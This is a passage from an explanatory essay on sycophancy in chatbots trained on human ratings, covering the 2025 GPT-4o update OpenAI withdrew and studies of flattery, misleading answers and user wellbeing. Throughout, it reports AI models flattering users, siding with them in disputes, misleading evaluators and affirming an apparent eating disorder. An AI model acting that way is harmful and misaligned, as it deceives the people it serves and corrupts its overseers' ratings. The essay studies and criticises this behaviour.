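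Training on later ratings removed the 1.09-point drop in satisfaction. This is the best result for any remedy here, but the test favoured it. One fact decided whether a purchase was suitable, the researchers could reveal it immediately, and participants were shopping to meet requirements the researchers had assigned. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports related harm from training on immediate satisfaction. More than 80% of responses received the top rating after RLHF, but empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other misleading language became more common in a shopping test.

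Later ratings would be harder to use for medical advice. Suppose 95 in 100 week-long headaches clear up on their own. Most people whom a chatbot told not to worry would later be pleased with the advice, including some who should have seen a doctor. The developer would need reports from the other five, and would have to weight them heavily enough to reflect the harm. Simulating the outcome requires a model that can predict the headache's likely cause, which is much harder than checking a product's resolution. Liang and colleagues accept that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences are complicated and slow to appear.

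### Helping raters check

Giving people more time or hiring experts would be a more obvious remedy. Readers without a time limit established QuALITY's correct answers, which suggests that time can make a large difference. But Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit or their evaluators' expertise, so we can't tell from their study how much of the increase in mistakes either would prevent. All ten of their programming evaluators had experience with Python, but with a ten-minute limit, that experience clearly wasn't enough to keep a trained model from misleading them.

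AI systems could also help people check answers, for instance by writing tests or criticisms, or by splitting a task into smaller parts. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most studies of such help hadn't tested it on subtle, misleading errors.

The help itself can also mislead. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies of people who judge with access to an AI system that they know is usually, but not always, right, and emphasises how hard it is to give them meaningful assistance. This may be because it is hard to do better than simply accepting the AI's verdicts. If its yes-or-no verdicts are right 90% of the time, a person who always accepts them is also right 90% of the time. Overruling some verdicts improves on this only if she is more than nine times as likely to overrule a wrong verdict as a right one. For an AI that is right with probability q, this ratio must exceed q/(1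 − q).

People can help more when the AI is less certain. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that an AI model checked facts more accurately than people when its confidence was high, but less accurately when its confidence was low. Combining the model's confident verdicts with people's verdicts on the other cases can therefore be more accurate than using either alone. One version passed cases to people when the model's confidence was 0.62 or lower. To improve accuracy at 0.62, a person needs to be only about 1.6 times as likely to overrule a wrong verdict as a right one. The researchers also tested eight ways of showing raters parts of the AI's output on 611 cases where its confidence was 0.75 or lower. Passing only low-confidence cases to people leaves the model's confident mistakes uncorrected.

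Another possible check is to look for warning signs inside the model that wrote the answer. Wen and colleagues tried this with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe was very good at detecting flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on the programs that had misled evaluators.

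## The 2025 GPT-4o update and users' own ratings

A ChatGPT user who clicks the thumbs-up button is rating an answer to her own question, so she knows what she meant and will use the answer herself. If hired labellers make mistakes because they judge answers to other people's questions, users' ratings should be better. In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward based on these clicks to the training of GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. Four days after it began releasing the new version, the company started withdrawing it because it was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

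According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts an example from Bloomberg in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger at the request of a user who pretended to have an eating disorder.

### What changed in training

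OpenAI first trains a new version on a broad set of good answers written by people or by other models. It then uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that are correct, helpful and safe, that follow the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave), and that users like. The weight on each of these rewards affects how the model behaves.

The April version combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. Some were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, and one was a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

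Changes that look harmless separately can together train a model to flatter. Suppose the primary reward is 1 point higher for a candid answer than for a flattering one, and each of three changes gives the flattering answer an extra 0.4 points. Any one change leaves the candid answer 0.6 points ahead, but all three together put the flattering answer 0.2 points ahead, so training makes it more likely.

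Clicks also contain less information than a labeller's comparison. The user usually sees one answer, so her thumbs-up doesn't show whether she would have preferred a franker one. OpenAI says the clicks are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That seems right, but a user may also give a thumbs-up to an answer with a problem she didn't notice.

### Good test results and a few uneasy testers

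OpenAI checked the new version in several ways before releasing it.

| Check | Result before release |
|---|---|
| Offline tests on prepared datasets | Generally good, including on behaviour, but none of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new version |
| Expert testers who talked to the model | Some thought it felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy |

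OpenAI had favourable numbers for the update, but a few experts felt vaguely uneasy about it. The company released it because users in the trial had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI had not built a test for it.

The trial was also unlikely to reveal rare but serious harm. Suppose users rate 100,000 replies, and one in 1,000 encourages something dangerous. Even if all 100 of those replies get a thumbs-down, the approval rate falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. If the update raises approval by 2 points among everyone else, the trial will look like a success.

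OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage, user feedback and internal signals had convinced the company that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

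User feedback helped to reveal the problem, although it had probably contributed to it too. The feedback that revealed the problem may have been of a different kind from the feedback that contributed to it. Someone can enjoy one flattering reply and still object to an assistant that flatters her every time, and she may notice the pattern only after several conversations.

OpenAI was in a position to know what it had changed, what its tests found and when it acted, but it was less sure what had caused the sycophancy. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said without qualification that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account three days later, OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and said that each change "may have played a part" and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some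 cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

It is therefore plausible, but not established, that thumbs-up clicks caused GPT-4o's flattery. OpenAI could test this by training the same version again without the reward from clicks and comparing the two, but neither account reports such a comparison.

### Whether people's choices reward agreement

Researchers had distrusted human ratings well before the update. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) examined 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness portion of Anthropic's public comparison data. GPT-4 marked 23 features in each pair, and matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

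Users are often right, so agreeing with them is often appropriate. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) therefore considered whether the user's claim was valid when it examined Anthropic's comparisons and two other datasets. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The study concludes that preference data can encourage agreement in some cases, depending on the subject and how the ratings were collected, but do not encourage flattery in every case.

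Overoptimisation can exaggerate even a small bias in the data. The bias may also be hard to separate from something developers want. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* points out that assuming the user is right can make an answer seem more helpful.

### Advice about quarrels

Flattery is hardest to detect in personal advice, because there is often no correct answer to compare the advice with. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots that affirm a person's actions or self-image. They collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but eleven AI models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

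The researchers then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes like these and read a reply saying they were right or one saying they were wrong. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table compares people who received affirming replies with people who received critical ones. The first two rows use seven-point scales.

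| Effect of affirming replies | Imagined dispute | Own dispute |
|---|---|---|
| How right people thought they were | +2.04 points | +1.04 points |
| Willingness to apologise, make amends or change | −1.45 points | −0.49 points |
| Rating of the replies' quality | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the AI again for similar questions | +13% | +13% |

People rated the affirming replies higher even though those replies made them less willing to repair the relationship. A developer who collected only the quality ratings would see an improvement.

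The comparison doesn't measure how much people like flattery, though. In the second experiment, the researchers instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Most of us would mark down a chatbot that condemned us for eight rounds, especially if we were partly in the right. Cheng and colleagues also deliberately chose ambiguous situations, and nobody heard the other person's side, so some participants who became less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. This is less of a problem in the first experiment, because Reddit users had already judged the behaviour to be wrong.

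Participants also called the affirming chatbot objective, fair or unbiased about as often as they did the critical one. If they thought they were getting an impartial opinion, their high ratings don't show that they wanted flattery. Like the evaluators who approved wrong answers, they may have wanted a sound judgment and wrongly believed they had received one.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published a later version in *Science* under the same title, with three experiments and 2,405 participants. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that neither a neutral, machine-like tone nor telling people that an AI wrote the reply changed the effect. A warning label with only the words "written by AI" therefore seems unlikely to help, though "this chatbot will take your side" might, since it would correct the belief that the chatbot is impartial.

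### Thumbs-up clicks on real conversations

Experiments can show that flattery raises ratings, but not what users approve of in ordinary conversations. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined this using data from Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They looked for conversations that could disempower the user, which they define as giving her false beliefs, leading her to make value judgments that aren't authentically hers, or leading her to act against her own values. For example, a chatbot might agree that her neighbours are conspiring against her, call her partner a narcissist, or write every message she sends him.

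AI classifiers sorted 1.5 million conversations. Fewer than one in 1,000 had severe potential for false beliefs, the most common severe kind. The researchers studied approval in a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

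The result changed when the transcript contained signs of actual harm. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, but users who had acted against their values gave ratings well below average. Some of the latter had sent messages that Claude drafted and then wrote things like "it wasn't me". These users resemble the shoppers in Liang and colleagues' experiment, whose ratings fell once they learned what they had bought. But the classifiers relied partly on expressions of regret to identify these users, so their low ratings are hardly surprising.

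Sharma and colleagues also can't show that users preferred the harmful element, because each rating applied to the whole conversation and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a different reply. Someone who asked for a message to her sister might have clicked thumbs-up because the message was well written. "Potential" is a broad category, which could include many people who used the chatbot's help without regretting it. The data do show that a developer can't rely on thumbs-down ratings to identify these conversations.

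The bias in users' clicks doesn't necessarily carry over to the trained model. The researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and scored them with one of Anthropic's reward models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing the highest-scoring reply to each prompt barely changed the share of disempowering replies. The reward model therefore didn't reproduce the strong preference for such replies that the clicks seemed to suggest, but it did little to filter them out either.

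### Liking, wanting and wellbeing over several weeks

A thumbs-up shows a developer how someone feels about a conversation at that moment. Psychologists distinguish this liking from wanting, the desire to continue or return, and neither always matches whether the experience benefits the person. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) measured all three in a trial with 2,028 British adults, who talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

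The researchers made five versions of one model by strengthening or weakening a pattern in its internal activity. The warmest versions joked, claimed to have feelings and acted as though they cared about the user, while the coldest were formal and distant. The experiment tests friendliness rather than flattery, although a model trained to please users could learn both.

| Measure | Warmer versions compared with colder ones |
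|---|---|
| Liking: how engaging the AI was, out of 100 | 11 points higher in the first session, 4 points higher in the twentieth |
| Wanting: sadness when conversations ended, out of 100 | 6 points higher on average, with the difference growing over the month |
| Wanting: intention to seek AI companionship in future, out of 100 | 6 points higher at the end |
| Emotional wellbeing | No detectable difference |
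| Social wellbeing | No detectable difference |

A developer who collected engagement ratings only after the first conversation would have overestimated the warmer versions' later advantage almost threefold. Those early ratings were also a poor guide to usefulness, because participants never found the warmer versions more helpful. The wellbeing results are fairly precise. For emotional wellbeing, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, so a meaningful average benefit or harm is unlikely.

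The evidence about wanting is less clear. Sadness grew mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the AI, and feeling a little sad about that isn't a sign of dependence. The researchers also let people spend extra time saying goodbye at the end, but overall the warmer versions didn't get significantly more goodbyes than the colder ones. More worryingly, 23% of participants across all versions came to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a warmer version instead of a colder one.

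OpenAI's promised remedy was to give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction. A developer that measures this by how often people come back will reward an AI that people miss but no longer enjoy. To measure satisfaction, it would have to ask people later whether the conversations had been worthwhile, and preferably measure some of the benefits separately.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to talk about personal problems every other day for three weeks with an AI that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging, or to use no AI. The neutral version offered several perspectives without taking sides, so it is a fairer comparison than the condemning chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' experiment.

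People found the sycophantic AI more helpful and understanding than the neutral one. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. But their satisfaction with their real social interactions averaged 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, though they didn't spend less time with other people. The difference is small, and Ibrahim and colleagues had planned the measure as exploratory, so the result needs replicating. Comparing two AI groups also can't show whether the sycophantic AI lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it.

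Another of their studies suggests that the high ratings reflected how the AI made people feel more than how useful they found its advice. After a single conversation, 391 people rated the sycophantic AI higher than the neutral one for emotional support, for making them feel valued and for giving them certainty about what to do. They did not rate it significantly higher for practical advice or new perspectives. A thumbs-up combines all these things, so it has a discriminant validity problem when developers use it to measure good advice.

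People can use a chatbot often and benefit from it. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a six-week randomised trial of a wellbeing app, participants used the app 3.5 days a week on average, although the study required only two. Their sense of belonging improved, while the control group's stayed roughly flat. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained companionship with chatbots to lower wellbeing among users of Character.AI, a site for talking to artificial characters. That study wasn't randomised, so people who were becoming lonelier may have turned to chatbots for that reason. Only 37% of participants completed the second survey about a year later.

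### Would it be paternalistic to override the ratings?

There is a serious argument for OpenAI's decision to release the update. Users in the trial liked the new version, while a few employees felt that something was off. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so if OpenAI had overruled its users because of its employees' taste, it would have been deciding how a large part of the world should want to be spoken to.

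Users also know things about their lives that developers don't. A user who has already heard ten candid opinions about her divorce may want one evening of sympathy. Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI that replaces a user's values with its own risks disempowering her, even if it is well-intentioned. They also accept that the high ratings they found could reflect a robust human desire to defer to someone else.

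Measures of wellbeing don't settle the question either. Reading novels for a month might not improve someone's score on a loneliness questionnaire, but we wouldn't conclude that she was wrong to enjoy them. If the person with the headache says he prefers the reassuring answer, we would need a good reason to say that he doesn't.

These are good reasons not to refuse a user's request for sympathy, but much weaker reasons to train a chatbot on her clicks. By clicking thumbs-up, she reports that she liked one reply. She hasn't asked the chatbot to agree with her next week, or to agree with everyone else, but a developer who builds a reward from clicks treats her as though she had. If the developer leaves her click out of the reward, she can still ask for sympathy.

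Correcting someone's mistake about what they are getting isn't paternalistic either. Many participants in Cheng and colleagues' study seem to have believed that the affirming chatbot was impartial. If they wanted an impartial opinion, getting one would satisfy their preference better than getting what they rated highly.

A defender of users' choices could answer that developers should offer several personalities and let people choose, which OpenAI said it would do. This seems better than inferring a preference from clicks, because users see the alternatives. Ibrahim and colleagues gave 500 people short conversations with the sycophantic, neutral and challenging AIs and asked which they would most like to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time. People who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while people who chose the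 challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

This is the best evidence here that many people want an agreeable chatbot even after trying the alternatives. But nobody told participants which AI was which, so they may not have realised that one would agree with whatever they said. A 54.6% vote also doesn't support making an agreeable chatbot the default for everyone, because the other 45.4% didn't choose it.

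### Standards for an assistant

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the idea that an assistant should aim to satisfy preferences at all. They argue that an AI with a particular role should meet the standards appropriate to that role. A general-purpose assistant should be a good assistant, which isn't the same as giving each user whatever she prefers or following every moral standard that people hold.

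Their argument starts from existing RLHF practice, in which labellers usually apply standards the developer has given them, such as harmlessness, rather than report what they would enjoy as users. The InstructGPT labellers worked this way. On this view, training aims at the standard, and ratings are only data from which a model can learn to approximate it. A labeller who dislikes cautious answers but marks one as the safer of two has given a valid rating, even though it doesn't reflect her preference.

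This would explain why thumbs-up clicks are a poor substitute for labellers' judgments, even though the user knows her own situation much better. She can click because the reply was funny, quick or took her side, without judging whether it was honest or well reasoned. A developer can still learn from her click, but first has to work out what it is evidence of. OpenAI meant roughly this when it said it was responsible for interpreting user feedback correctly.

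Under the theory, the standard can also vary with the task. A user's rating of a goldfish poem may be nearly all the evidence a developer needs, but a good assistant will tell the man with the headache when to see a doctor, whether or not he wants to hear it.

One objection is that somebody has to write the standards. Doctors still disagree about what a good doctor does, even though medicine has had a long time to work it out. General-purpose assistants have no comparable profession to draw on, so in practice the developer decides, which again raises the worry that a few employees will overrule millions of users. Carlson's preference for expert critics over the public raised a similar question about who should judge a landscape. Standards can also have unintended effects. For example, instructions to reward humility probably made InstructGPT hedge too much.

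Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' best reply is that ratings don't avoid this problem. A developer that trains on clicks has also chosen a standard, immediate approval, and how heavily to weigh it. Users can at least read and dispute a written standard. In its first account, OpenAI said it was exploring ways to gather broader, democratic feedback on ChatGPT's default behaviour. Asking people how an assistant should treat someone in a quarrel would still rely on their preferences, but these would be preferences about the rule, which people can consider when they aren't in a quarrel themselves.

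The two sides may agree about most users, because someone who respects preferences has no reason to defend ratings that rest on a false belief, and a good assistant will normally do what the user asks. They disagree about a user who knows that a chatbot is flattering her and wants it to continue. Cheng and colleagues think people's preferences may shift once they can see the sycophancy, just as we trust a friend less after learning that her praise was insincere. Researchers could test this by repeating Ibrahim and colleagues' choice between three AIs with an honest label on each. If most people still chose the one labelled as always taking their side, it would be much harder to say that they had been misled. Even then, their choice would not justify giving affirmations of hunger to someone with an eating disorder.
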